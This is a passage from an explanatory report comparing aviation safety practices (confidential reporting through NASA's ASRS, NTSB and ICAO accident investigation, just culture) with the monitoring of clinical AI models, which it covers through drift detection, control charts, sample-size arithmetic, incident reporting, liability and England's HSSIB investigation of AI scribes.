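An FAA order already required annual reviews of helicopter routes, but the agency could not produce records of any for Washington. A general duty to review was therefore not enough. An effective duty would specify how many close encounters require a decision, who must make it, and by when. It would also require that person to give written reasons for any decision to do nothing. The NTSB has asked the FAA to define close encounters objectively and publish a database of them. This would let anyone compare airports, though the recommendation does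 not set a number at which the FAA must act.

### How a clinical model drifts

A clinical model can become less accurate without anyone changing it. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* lists possible causes: changes in patients, clinical practice, equipment, coding systems and the data that other hospital systems supply. A hospital can look for the effects in the model's input data, its scores and its accuracy against confirmed diagnoses.

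A model's inputs are the quickest to check. If a laboratory starts reporting creatinine, a blood test of kidney function, in micromoles per litre instead of milligrams per decilitre, every value becomes about 88 times larger. A program that compares today's average with last month's would detect the change within hours. It could also track how many patients have no result for a test the model uses. But inputs can change harmlessly, as when a new clinic brings in younger patients whom the model scores accurately. Accuracy can also fall while the inputs look normal, for example if doctors begin using a drug that the model's data don't include.

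Changes in the output are just as quick to find and can be just as ambiguous. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021), Wong and colleagues found that daily alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model rose by 43% in the first weeks of the pandemic, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The model may have been mistaking COVID-19 for bacterial sepsis, or the remaining patients may have been sicker. The increase warranted investigation in either case because it gave nurses many more alerts to answer.

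Hospitals can tell whether the model has become less accurate only by comparing its predictions with confirmed diagnoses. They usually check discrimination, which is how well the model ranks sick patients above healthy ones, and calibration, which is how closely its predicted risks match actual rates. For example, about 20% of the patients given a 20% risk should have the condition. Hospitals should also check important groups of patients separately, because accuracy can fall seriously in one group while the average changes little.

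### Control charts

Every measurement varies by chance, so a hospital needs a rule for deciding when a poor monthly result is unlikely to be due to chance. A control chart plots each result against limits that results would rarely cross by chance alone. Suppose a model normally detects 90% of cases and the hospital confirms 30 cases a month. The model should detect about 27 of them. A conventional lower limit is three standard deviations below that, or about 22.

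This chart detects large failures quickly but smaller ones slowly. If sensitivity fell to 60%, the chance of reaching the limit in the first month would be about 96%. If it fell only to 85%, the chance in any month would be about 7%, and the hospital would wait 14 months on average for a warning. Raising the limit would shorten the wait but cause more false alarms.

A cumulative sum chart is better for detecting small, lasting changes because it carries evidence forward from one case to the next. To detect a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 85%, the hospital could add seven points for every case the model misses and subtract one for every case it detects, never letting the total go below zero. At 90% sensitivity, 100 cases add 70 points and subtract 90, so the total tends to stay low. At 85%, they add 105 and subtract 85, so it tends to climb. The hospital investigates when the total reaches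 a threshold chosen to keep false alarms tolerable.

### How many cases a hospital needs

The number of confirmed cases limits what any chart can do. Suppose a hospital will run one test for a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 85%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. The number of cases it needs is

n = [(1.645 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) ÷ 0.05]² ≈ 252.

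The values 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. If the model scores 100 patients a day and 1% have the disease, the hospital sees one case a day and needs about 250 days to collect enough cases. If 20 such hospitals pool their results, they need less than two weeks.

Pooling also limits the harm. A fall of five percentage points means about 13 extra missed cases among 252. If a faulty update affected all 20 hospitals, they would miss about 13 extra cases in total before finishing a pooled test, compared with about 250 if each hospital tested alone.

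This advantage disappears if the fault is local. If sensitivity falls to 85% at one hospital and stays at 90% at the other 19, the pooled figure falls by only a quarter of a percentage point, and the group would need more than 12 years to detect the drop with the same test. A network should chart each hospital separately as well as the total. It also has to make sure the hospitals are measuring the same thing, for instance by having them agree on a definition of sepsis.

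The calculation is optimistic because it assumes the hospital knows the original sensitivity was exactly 90%. If the hospital had to estimate that figure too, it would need about 540 cases before the change and 540 after. The review *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* found registered trials for very few authorised devices, so many hospitals will have to estimate their own starting figure.

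Hospitals could do all of this without sharing patients' records. Each could send monthly counts of patients scored, alerts, confirmed cases and missed cases, along with the model's version and threshold. A neutral organisation could combine the counts, as MITRE does for airlines.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

A hospital may need years to learn whether a mammogram was really clear, whereas an airline can know within days how fast an aircraft was flying at 500 feet. The main outcome of the Swedish breast-screening trial, interval cancer, took up to two years to appear. If an update in January 2026 made similar software miss more cancers, a clinic using the same measure would not have complete results until early 2028. The supplier might have replaced the software twice by then.

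In the meantime, clinics can track measures that are available sooner, such as the proportion of women they recall for more tests and the number of cancers screening finds. A sudden drop in either would justify an investigation. But neither measure would necessarily show that a model was finding more harmless cancers and missing more dangerous ones.

Some outcomes are never recorded, and they are more likely to be missing for patients the model did not flag. Suppose 100 patients have a disease and the model flags 80 of them. Doctors test all 80 and confirm the diagnosis. Of the 20 patients the model missed, only ten are ever diagnosed. The hospital will calculate a sensitivity of 80 out of 90, or 89%, when the true figure is 80%.

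Reviewing a random sample of unflagged patients would correct this, but in the earlier example, with 1% prevalence and 90% sensitivity, staff would have to examine about 1,000 records to find each missed case. It would be more efficient to sample heavily from patients who later needed intensive care or an unexpected treatment, and lightly from everyone else, then adjust the totals for the different sampling rates.

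### When a useful alert looks inaccurate

Treatment creates another problem. Suppose an alert predicts which patients will deteriorate, and 50 patients on one ward would do so without extra treatment. The alert flags 100 patients, including 40 of those 50, so its sensitivity is 80% and 40% of its alerts are correct. Doctors then treat the flagged patients early and prevent half of the 40 deteriorations.

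The records will show that 20 flagged and 10 unflagged patients deteriorated. The alert's sensitivity seems to have fallen from 80% to 67%, and only 20% of its alerts now look correct. A control chart might signal a problem because the alert was helping. If the developer retrained the model on these records, the new version could classify such patients as low risk and stop flagging the people who benefited most. A retraining plan that the FDA approved in advance could repeat this mistake every year.

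Monitoring can also make an alert look more accurate than it is. If an alert prompts doctors to order blood cultures and antibiotics, and the hospital uses those orders to define sepsis, the hospital will count some patients as having sepsis partly because the alert fired.

Flight data monitoring mostly avoids this problem because it measures the hazard rather than the accident. If a crew abandons a landing because the approach is too fast, the recorder still contains the fast approach. Hospitals can sometimes do the same, as when a biopsy after a mammogram shows whether cancer was present, whatever treatment follows. There is often no such test for deterioration, and the most reliable solution is to withhold the alert for a random group of patients and compare the results. That is easiest to defend while doctors don't know whether the alert helps, and perhaps only for patients whose scores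 are close to the threshold. Otherwise, the hospital should at least record which patients were treated because of an alert, and avoid retraining the model as if nobody had intervened.

### What hospitals do now

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025), a federal analysis of hospital survey data, reports that 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. About four in five of those hospitals said they evaluated or monitored models after putting them into use, which could mean anything from a daily control chart to a single check.

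*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 clinical AI deployment studies. Nearly all had involved clinicians in developing and testing the software, but none reported a formal way for them to keep overseeing it after launch. The title overstates this finding, because a hospital may have had arrangements that the published study left out, and analysts may have been monitoring the model without a formal role for clinicians. Still, doctors and nurses are likely to notice problems that a monitoring chart misses, such as alerts that arrive after treatment has started, and none of the 12 studies described a regular way for them to report such problems.

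Two broader reviews also found little to copy. According to *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, the best evidence on live monitoring comes from a few studies, mostly in rich countries and weighted towards radiology. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* concludes that oversight after deployment exists but remains "incompletely specified" and unevenly practised. There is good reason to think monitoring would detect some failures, but little direct evidence about which methods work best in an ordinary hospital.

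In September 2025 the FDA requested public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real-world use, including which metrics and data sources to use and what should trigger a response. Comments closed on 1 December 2025. The request imposed no new duties on manufacturers. In a discussion paper of August 2026, the agency was still asking how to monitor generative AI devices after sale.

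In the meantime, hospitals and suppliers can each assume that the other is watching. Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, argues that responsibility for monitoring and correcting clinical AI is often unclear or inconsistently carried out, and proposes a framework that assigns it at each stage of a product's life. A purchase contract could assign some of this responsibility immediately, by requiring the supplier to watch for faults across all its customers and the hospital to watch its own data and patients. It could also name the person who must decide what to do when a chart crosses its limit, give them a week to decide, and require the hospital to switch the alert off if they have not decided by then. Switching off is a reasonable default only if staff can still care for patients safely without the alert, so the hospital would first need to plan and practise working without it.

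## Confidential reporting and protection from blame

Recorded data can show that an aircraft descended too early, but often only the crew can explain that they misunderstood an instruction. Many other mistakes leave no trace because somebody corrected them in time. Aviation therefore asks people to report their own errors and gives them some protection from punishment when they do. Health care has tried to copy this for more than 20 years.

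### A warning that reached only one airline

On 1 December 1974, TWA flight 514 hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended to 1,800 feet too soon. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United told its own pilots, but no system existed to warn pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

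The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975, but it also fines pilots and suspends their licences. It recognised that this role "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program", according to a statement quoted in AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. So the FAA asked NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to collect and analyse the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. NASA still runs it, and the FAA helps pay for it.

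### How NASA handles a report

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes the process:

1. **Submission.** A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else describes what happened, online or on paper. The reporter's name and contact details go on a separate identification strip at the top of the form.
2. **Screening.** Two analysts, drawn from a staff of experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, read the report within five working days. If it describes an urgent hazard, they can send out a warning at this stage, without names.
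3. **Analysis.** The analysts combine reports about the same event and choose which ones to study in detail. They may telephone the reporter to clarify something.
4. **Removal of identities.** NASA returns the strip to the reporter as a dated receipt and keeps no copy. It deletes anything else that could identify the people involved, then destroys the original report.
5. **Publication.** The reports that analysts studied in detail go into a public database, and some appear in a monthly newsletter.

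The reporter gets two kinds of protection, which the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out. The FAA may not ask NASA who sent a report or use the report to punish anyone. The other protection applies when the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, for example from radar. It may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspension if the pilot meets four conditions:

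- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they should have known about it.

The returned strip proves that the pilot met the deadline. Confidentiality does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA forwards reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, with the names attached. These protections, like the rules on flight data, do not bind the airline.

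NASA can't order anyone to fix a hazard, but it alerts an organisation that can, and sometimes that organisation fixes it. After one report in 2023, the FAA found that pilots' and controllers' charts showed a holding pattern turning in different directions, and it arranged a correction. Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X that pilots could miss in bad weather. NASA chose these examples as successes, so they don't show how often an alert leads to a change. The Washington controllers who proposed moving a helicopter route had reported the danger directly to the responsible agency, but it did not act.

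### Reporting to the airline

Airlines also run their own Aviation Safety Action Programs (ASAPs). A committee reviews each report and tries to agree on a response. It usually has one member from the airline, one from the FAA and one from the employees' union. The FAA therefore takes part in the review, which it never does in NASA's program. In return for accepting the FAA's involvement, employees have their reports heard by people who can change the airline's training or procedures. The committee can normally resolve an honest mistake without punishment, but it excludes reports that involve crime, drugs or alcohol, deliberate falsification or intentional disregard for safety.

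Aviation Safety Action Programs (ASAPs) depend on a negotiated agreement that any party can leave, and employees have to trust the airline as well as the FAA. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) requires less trust but yields less information, because NASA can't ask the crew more questions once it has deleted their names.

### Why the number of reports is not a rate

ASRS averaged 11,000 reports a month in 2025, according to AIN (2025). It has received more than 2.3 million reports since 1976 and issued over 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. In February 2026, NASA received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts.

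These numbers can't show whether flying is getting safer, because the number of reports depends on both the number of incidents and the share that people report, and NASA doesn't know that share. If incidents rose 20%, from 1,000 to 1,200, while the share reported fell from 30% to 20%, reports would fall 20%, from 300 to 240, and flying would appear safer.

Organisations have interpreted both high and falling numbers of reports as good signs. Either interpretation could be right, but the number of reports alone can't establish it. When reports to ASRS reached a high level in 2023, NASA called it a "positive indication of a healthy safety culture", according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. The Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF), which runs a shared ASAP for smaller operators, saw its reports fall. It received 2,079 reports about 1,458 events in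 2025. ACSF's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* attributes the decline to safety improvements, though the foundation plans to check for "Reporting Fatigue".

The mix of reports is also skewed. Mechanics sent only 3% of the February reports, which is weak evidence of how many problems begin in maintenance. Pilots have the most to gain from reporting when they think the FAA may already know about a mistake, so violations that show up on radar are probably over-represented. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns that the agency does not verify reports.

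Reports are still very good at revealing that a hazard exists. One accurate report of two contradictory aeronautical charts is enough to justify correcting them, however rarely such contradictions occur. A hospital should likewise use reports about AI to discover kinds of failure, and rely on the monitoring described earlier to measure how common they are.

### Three clinicians and a just culture

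The FAA's waiver forgives inadvertent violations but not deliberate ones. Safety specialists now call this approach "just culture". Organisations that follow it don't punish honest mistakes that are reported, but still punish recklessness and intentional violations. A widely used version, associated with the American safety consultant David Marx, adds a middle category of "at-risk behaviour", in which a person takes a shortcut without recognising the danger. Managers are supposed to respond with coaching and find out why the shortcut was attractive. The psychologist James Reason popularised a useful test for honest mistakes, which is whether a colleague with similar training would have done the same thing in the same circumstances.

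Protection from blame is not supposed to depend on the outcome, so a doctor who makes an honest mistake deserves the same treatment whether the patient dies or recovers. Three hypothetical cases suggest how well this principle works for medical AI.

**A radiologist follows a wrong recommendation.** The software marks a mammogram as normal, and the radiologist agrees and misses a cancer. Reason's test strongly suggests an honest mistake. In the experiment with planted errors described earlier, even very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. If the clinic requires an unaided reading first and the radiologist has stopped doing one, that is at-risk behaviour, and a manager should ask whether the clinic has allowed enough time for unaided readings. Signing off scans without opening them would be reckless.

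In a hypothetical case, a nurse responds to a sepsis alert by examining the patient, finds nothing worrying and does not call a doctor. The alert proves correct when the patient deteriorates overnight. About seven in ten of the alert's warnings are false, so a nurse who overrides it after a proper examination will usually be right. Judging the nurse by this patient's outcome would be hindsight. Dismissing the alert without examining the patient is harder to excuse, though if the whole ward does it, the alert's threshold is probably a bigger problem than the nurse's conduct.

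Hospitals have to consider together how they treat staff who follow bad AI advice and staff who reject good advice. If a hospital punishes both, staff can't protect themselves by exercising judgement. If it punishes only those who reject good advice, staff will learn to agree with the software, which would strengthen automation bias. The law may also encourage them to agree. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) reports that the standard of care, against which courts measure a doctor's conduct, may come to include the use of AI.

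Suppose a doctor asks an unapproved consumer chatbot about a drug dose late at night, gets a wrong answer, and notices the error just before giving the drug. The doctor chose to use the tool, so this is not an honest slip. If the doctor knew about a clear ban and had an approved alternative, the simple definition of just culture allows punishment. But the hospital may have had a vague policy and no alternative, and half the doctor's colleagues may also use unapproved chatbots.

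Whatever the hospital decides, it needs to hear about this case more than the other two, because the chatbot doesn't appear in its own records. The FAA's two protections suggest a way to get the report. A pilot who deliberately breaks a rule loses the waiver of penalty, but the FAA still can't use the pilot's NASA report as evidence. A hospital could likewise promise never to use a confidential report for discipline, while keeping the right to act on what it learns from other sources. Some people would escape punishment this way, but without the promise the hospital would probably never have known about them.

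### Copies in health care

The closest copy of ASRS was the Patient Safety Reporting System, which NASA and the US Department of Veterans Affairs agreed in 2000 to create for the department's national network of hospitals. Hospital staff sent reports to NASA, which removed the names and looked for hazards, while the department kept its own internal reporting system for local problems. Little published evidence shows whether the NASA system made veterans' care safer. NASA no longer runs it, but does run a similar system for railway workers.

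In 2005, Congress passed a law that lets hospitals send reports to patient safety organisations, independent bodies that the government certifies. The law makes the reports and the analysis privileged, so a patient's lawyer generally can't obtain them for a malpractice case. It also forbids hospitals from punishing employees for reporting in good faith. The privilege doesn't cover the patient's medical record, and it has exceptions, including for some criminal cases.

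England has a national reporting system. Health service staff usually report to their employer, which passes the report to a central service, now called Learn from Patient Safety Events. Its predecessor opened in 2003 and was receiving more than two million reports a year by the end of the 2010s, about 15 times as many as ASRS receives. NASA can have two experts read every report, but a service as large as England's has to concentrate on the most serious ones and search the rest for patterns. Employers also see most reports first, so the English system lacks NASA's independence when worried staff are deciding whether to report.

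### What hospitals miss, and what they do with the rest

Hospitals collect millions of incident reports but still miss most of the harm that researchers can find in patients' records. Sari and colleagues (2007), in *Sensitivity of routine system for reporting patient safety incidents in an NHS hospital*, reviewed 1,006 admissions to one English hospital and found harm from safety incidents in 110, of which the hospital's reporting system had picked up six.

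The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services made a similar comparison in *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) and found that staff had reported about 14% of harmful events among Medicare patients. Staff had not thought they were supposed to report most of the others, so protection from blame would not have led them to report those events.

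ECRI, an American non-profit that studies patient safety, ranked a culture of blame eighth among its main patient safety concerns for 2026, and failure to recognise and report harm fifth. These problems may affect some professions more than others. In *Voluntary electronic reporting of medical errors and adverse events* (2006), Milch and colleagues found that nurses filed nearly half of the reports at 26 US hospitals and doctors fewer than 2%. Doctors receive much of the advice that diagnostic AI produces, so a reporting system they ignore will miss many of the AI's errors.

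The evidence that reports lead to change is mixed. The inspector general's *Patient Safety Organizations* (2019) reports that 59% of general hospitals worked with such an organisation, and 80% of those thought its feedback had helped to prevent harm, though this is the hospitals' own opinion. However, the same office's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025) found that hospitals investigated few of the events they recorded and made improvements after even fewer.

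Macrae (2016) argues in *The problem with incident reporting* that health care copied the wrong part of aviation's system. Hospitals collected as many reports as they could, whereas airlines had put more effort into investigating the informative ones. The argument fits the evidence well. NASA credits ASRS with helping to shape several lasting changes, including the 1981 rule against unnecessary cockpit conversation during critical phases of flight. But these changes took years of analysis after the reports arrived. NASA also concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

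### Errors that nobody attributes to AI

In August 2026 ECRI extended its Problem Reporting Network, a free and confidential service that has taken reports about medical devices since 1972, to cover suspected AI errors. Clinicians can report a mistake even if someone caught it before it reached a patient. ECRI's engineers and clinicians investigate each report, tell the person who sent it what they found, and publish a warning if they identify a hazard. The service accepts reports about chatbots and about ambient scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the notes. Manufacturers' mandatory reports to the FDA cover only products that count as medical devices, so they leave out much of this software.

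ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance. Over the previous year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine per cent, or about 11 people, said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision. The survey is too small and specialised to estimate how often AI harms patients. But more than a third of respondents did not know whether they had seen an error, even though many respondents have the job of finding them.

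Suppose an AI scribe transcribes "she stopped taking warfarin in May" as a note that the patient takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. A week later, a second doctor reads the note and avoids a painkiller that interacts with warfarin, so the patient gets a less effective drug. The second doctor has no reason to suspect the software, because the note looks ordinary and has a colleague's name on it.

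Other failures are even less visible. In *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026), legal and medical experts point out that an AI system that ranks patients by urgency can put someone too far down the list without the attending doctor knowing. A program can also base a sensible recommendation on an outdated diagnosis or incomplete test results that the doctor can't check.

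An AI error therefore has to pass several stages before anyone reports it. As an invented example, suppose that staff notice half of all AI errors, suspect AI in 30% of those, and report 20% of the ones they suspect. Only 3% of the errors would then produce a report that mentions AI. If a perfect just culture tripled willingness to report to 60%, the figure would rise to 9%. It would also rise to 9% if AI's contributions were labelled clearly enough that staff suspected it 90% of the time. Both changes together would raise it to 27%. The example illustrates why protecting people from blame can't be the whole answer.

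ECRI recommends that clinicians document when AI has influenced a decision, according to Medical Economics (2026). They can do this only when they know AI was involved. Having the software mark its output automatically would be more reliable, because every sentence from an AI scribe and every automated ranking would stay identifiable in the patient's record. An investigator could then look for AI's involvement even if the person who filed the report never suspected it.

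US hospitals already have some guidance on where to send such reports. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most of them, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and academic group, published guidance on responsible use of AI. One of its seven elements is voluntary, "blinded" reporting of AI safety events to an independent body, without identifying the people involved. Under the guidance, hospitals can report through existing patient safety organisations rather than wait for a new body. But because reporting is voluntary, a hospital that admits a problem while its competitors stay silent can lose more than it gains.

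On 3 December 2026, ECRI (2026) announced that the FDA had awarded it a contract to monitor how AI-enabled devices perform in use. ECRI's knowledge of devices makes it a natural choice, but if it draws on confidential reports for this work, hospitals will want to know what the FDA can see. NASA and the FAA settled what the FAA could see in a written agreement before ASRS took its first report, and an FAA regulation reinforces that agreement.

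### Fear of being sued

Most pilots who report a mistake worry about their licence or their job. Doctors worry about those too, but they also face malpractice claims from patients. A waiver like the FAA's would not protect them from those claims, because a medical regulator can't waive a patient's right to sue.

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' group, published a framework on liability for clinical AI in October 2026. It divides responsibility among doctors, developers and the organisations that deploy the software. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that the framework also targets indemnification clauses. These are contract terms that can make a hospital or doctor cover the supplier's losses if someone sues. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*,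 reports that the AMA argues doctors should not have to be the safeguard against AI harming patients when they have little control over how the software is built and deployed.

In November the association went further and asked for laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product injures a patient despite being used as intended. Bettelheim describes an Alabama case that helps explain the request. After a death involving a screening tool for heart abnormalities, the developer escaped liability because the software's licence left final medical decisions to doctors.

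This protection would probably encourage some reports. The radiologist who followed a wrong recommendation could describe what happened without supplying evidence for a lawsuit against themselves. But the nurse who overrode the alert might not count as having used the software as intended, and the doctor who used the chatbot almost certainly would not. Developers and hospitals would also have more reason to discourage reports if liability moved to them, and they control the software's records and often the reporting system.

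The AMA has said that worries about liability make doctors hesitate to adopt AI, but this does not show that reducing liability would lead to more reports. The inspector general's findings suggest that many errors would go unreported anyway. A narrower reform would keep doctors' liability roughly as it is and ensure that the existing privilege for patient safety organisations clearly covers reports about AI.

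### Confidentiality and the injured patient

Harmed patients may reasonably object that this protection lets hospitals and suppliers hide. A patient whose cancer the software missed may never learn that software was involved. If the only written account is in a privileged report, the patient can't seek compensation or even ask the right questions. Other hospitals considering the same product may not learn of the failure either.

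ASRS is a weaker precedent for secrecy than people sometimes assume, because it does not protect reports of accidents. Aviation defines an accident to include any death or serious injury during a flight, so ASRS confidentiality mainly covers events in which nobody was badly hurt. Health care copied ASRS but went further, extending privilege to reports about patients who were seriously injured or died.

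Under a fairer arrangement, the hospital would tell the patient what happened, including any known part that AI played, and put those facts in the medical record. Staff could still speak confidentially about why it happened and who was tired or confused. England has required health service organisations to tell patients about serious safety incidents since 2014, but they can't disclose AI's part in an incident if nobody realises it contributed.

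The University of Michigan's experience suggests that this openness would not bring the extra lawsuits hospitals may fear. After its health system began admitting errors and offering compensation, new claims fell from about 7.0 to 4.5 a month for every 100,000 patient encounters, according to *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia and colleagues, 2010). Claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so the programme may not explain the whole decline, but it clearly did not cause a large increase in litigation.

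The public should also be able to see which products the reports concern. NASA removes people's names from its database but keeps enough detail for researchers to study what went wrong. A database of AI errors could do the same, naming the product and its version but not the clinician or the patient. Suppliers would reasonably object that the reports are unverified, so each entry should include the supplier's response and state whether anyone has investigated.

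## Independent accident investigation

A confidential report is one person's account of an event, so an investigator still has to find out what happened and why. After an aircraft accident, a government body does this work. It is separate from the regulator and cannot punish anyone. England has copied this arrangement for health care, and researchers and members of Congress have proposed American versions.

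### The international rules

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the rules for accident investigations in Annex 13 to its founding treaty. Under the annex, the sole aim of an investigation is to prevent accidents, and investigators do not apportion blame or liability. The country where the accident happened normally leads the investigation, through an authority that must be independent of its aviation regulator.

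The countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft may each send a representative, who can bring advisers from the airline or manufacturer. American investigators and Boeing engineers took part in the Indonesian and Ethiopian inquiries into the 737 MAX under this rule. The lead country must circulate a preliminary report within 30 days and should publish the final one within a year if it can. It must also protect cockpit voice recordings and witness statements. Releasing them for another purpose requires a decision that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to future investigations.

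### How the NTSB investigates

Congress requires the NTSB to investigate every civil aviation accident in the United States, determine its probable cause and recommend ways to prevent another (NTSB, *FY 2024 Annual Performance Report*, 2025). The agency has been fully independent of the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, since 1975. It can therefore name the FAA's failures as a cause, as it did after the Washington collision.

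Investigators first secure the wreckage and the recorders. An airliner's flight data recorder keeps at least the last 25 hours of readings, such as speed, control positions and autopilot modes. A second recorder keeps the last two hours of cockpit sound on many aircraft, and the last 25 hours on newer ones. The NTSB may publish a transcript of the relevant conversation, but US law forbids it to release the recording.

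The NTSB then invites organisations with technical knowledge to join the investigation as "parties". These usually include the manufacturer, the airline and the pilots' union, and the FAA takes part by right. Lawyers and insurers may not join. The parties help to collect facts and can propose findings, but NTSB staff write the analysis, and the agency's board members vote on the probable cause of major accidents. The arrangement has a weakness, because the manufacturer often has the most to lose from the findings. But it also often knows the most about the equipment, and without its engineers investigators might take months to understand a complicated system.

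US law keeps the board's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, although courts can still hear the facts that its investigators collected.

### How often organisations follow recommendations

The NTSB can recommend a change at any point in an investigation, but cannot order it. The Department of Transportation must reply within 90 days and may refuse.

A seaplane accident shows how slow even a successful recommendation can be. In September 2022 a de Havilland Otter pitched nose-down and crashed near Mutiny Bay, Washington, killing all ten people on board. A missing lock ring had allowed part of the tail's trim mechanism to unscrew in flight. The manufacturer now tells mechanics to fit a new ring whenever they repair or dismantle the mechanism, and has rewritten the assembly instructions. The NTSB accepted these changes in April 2026, more than three and a half years after the crash, according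 to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*.

The NTSB has issued over 15,800 recommendations since 1967, more than a third of them about aviation. In 2025 it issued 131 and closed 76 older ones, 67 (88%) as acceptable and nine as unacceptable. The long-run acceptance rate is a little lower. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) gives yearly rates between 80.5% and 82.5% from 1988 to 2008, and ISHN's *NTSB closes 8 safety recommendations* reports a rate above 80% about a decade later.

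These are high rates for an agency that can only persuade, but the NTSB itself decides which responses are acceptable, and the figures cover all forms of transport. They also give little indication of how quickly organisations act. *Up in the Air*, an analysis by journalists at InvestigateTV, found that organisations take years to act on some aviation recommendations and never adopt some critical ones, even as more people die. The FAA told the trade publication The Air Current that it had fully addressed seven of the nearly three dozen recommendations it received after the Washington collision, and planned to address more than half by the end of 2027. In a July statement (NTSB, 2026), the NTSB's chair complained that the country was "no closer today to addressing many of the serious safety gaps".

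### England's health safety investigators

The British government set up the Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB) in 2017 and modelled it on the Air Accidents Investigation Branch, Britain's counterpart to the NTSB. HSIB worked inside the health service it investigated, under ministerial directions, according to NHS Providers' *Sections 109-135; Schedules 13, 14 and 15*.

In October 2023 the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) replaced the Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB), with legal independence and stronger powers. HSSIB can enter premises and demand documents. It can also seize evidence and compel people to speak to its investigators (RCPCH, *HSIB will become HSSIB in Oct 2023*, 2023). It covers both private and public health care in England. Organisations must respond to its recommendations but need not follow them.

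In return for these powers, the law gives witnesses a "safe space". With some exceptions, HSSIB may not disclose what they tell it, but the High Court can order disclosure if it judges that justice requires it. Unlike NASA's confidential reporting system, the safe space protects evidence about patients who died or suffered serious harm.

It is hard to tell how much HSSIB has improved care. HSSIB (2026) reports that it published 16 investigations with 20 recommendations in the year to March 2026. It also reports that better diagnosis of aortic dissection, a tear in the body's main artery, helps more than 300 additional patients a year get life-saving treatment. HSSIB presents this as an example of its influence, but other changes in emergency care may have contributed.

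A government-commissioned review by Penny Dash, published in July 2025, found that safety investigations in general produced many recommendations without tangible improvements, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's fact sheet *Health Bill* (May 2026). HSSIB's defenders replied that it contributed little to this problem. According to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 59* (2026), an opposition health spokesperson told a parliamentary committee in July 2026 that HSSIB had made only 56 recommendations, compared with 1,400 from 30 public inquiries. These counts do not measure whether patients became safer.

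### A merger that the government abandoned

The Dash review recommended moving HSSIB's work to the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects hospitals and can prosecute them. The government included the move in its Health Bill in May 2026. Ministers argued that HSSIB was too isolated to have much effect, and that hospitals would take more notice of recommendations from their regulator. They promised to stop the CQC's inspectors from seeing witnesses' evidence, using what Nuffield Trust's *What does the Health Bill do* (2026) calls an "internal wall".

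Critics doubted that staff would trust the wall. HSSIB's interim chief executive, Rosie Benneyworth, also told MPs that a unit inside the CQC would find it very difficult to comment on the CQC's work. The CQC also saw a conflict and described a case in which its regulatory arm would ask a court to admit a confidential report while its investigators argued against this, according to a news item on Patient Safety Learning's website.

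The government dropped the plan, as Patient Safety Learning's *Proposals to transfer the Health Services Safety Investigations Body functions* (2026) reports. On 22 October, the Department of Health and Social Care revised its fact sheet to say that the bill would preserve HSSIB's current status. HSSIB therefore remains independent, which was probably the better outcome for investigating AI, because an investigator may need to criticise regulators' decisions about which products reach patients and how hospitals must supervise them.

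### An investigation of AI scribes

HSSIB has been investigating one kind of medical AI, ambient scribes in hospitals, since August 2026, according to HTN's *Investigation launches into use of ambient voice technology in hospitals* (2026). HSSIB explains in *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* that it is investigating because hospitals are adopting scribes quickly and most research has dealt with the time they save rather than their risks. It also found signs that the routes for reporting AI incidents are too immature to give confidence that anyone is spotting new dangers.

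The investigators will focus on adults in acute hospitals. They want to know how AI scribes have harmed or might harm patients, and who believes they are accountable for preventing that harm. They will use a framework designed for AI systems in general, so the method may be useful for other products. The report is due in summer 2027.

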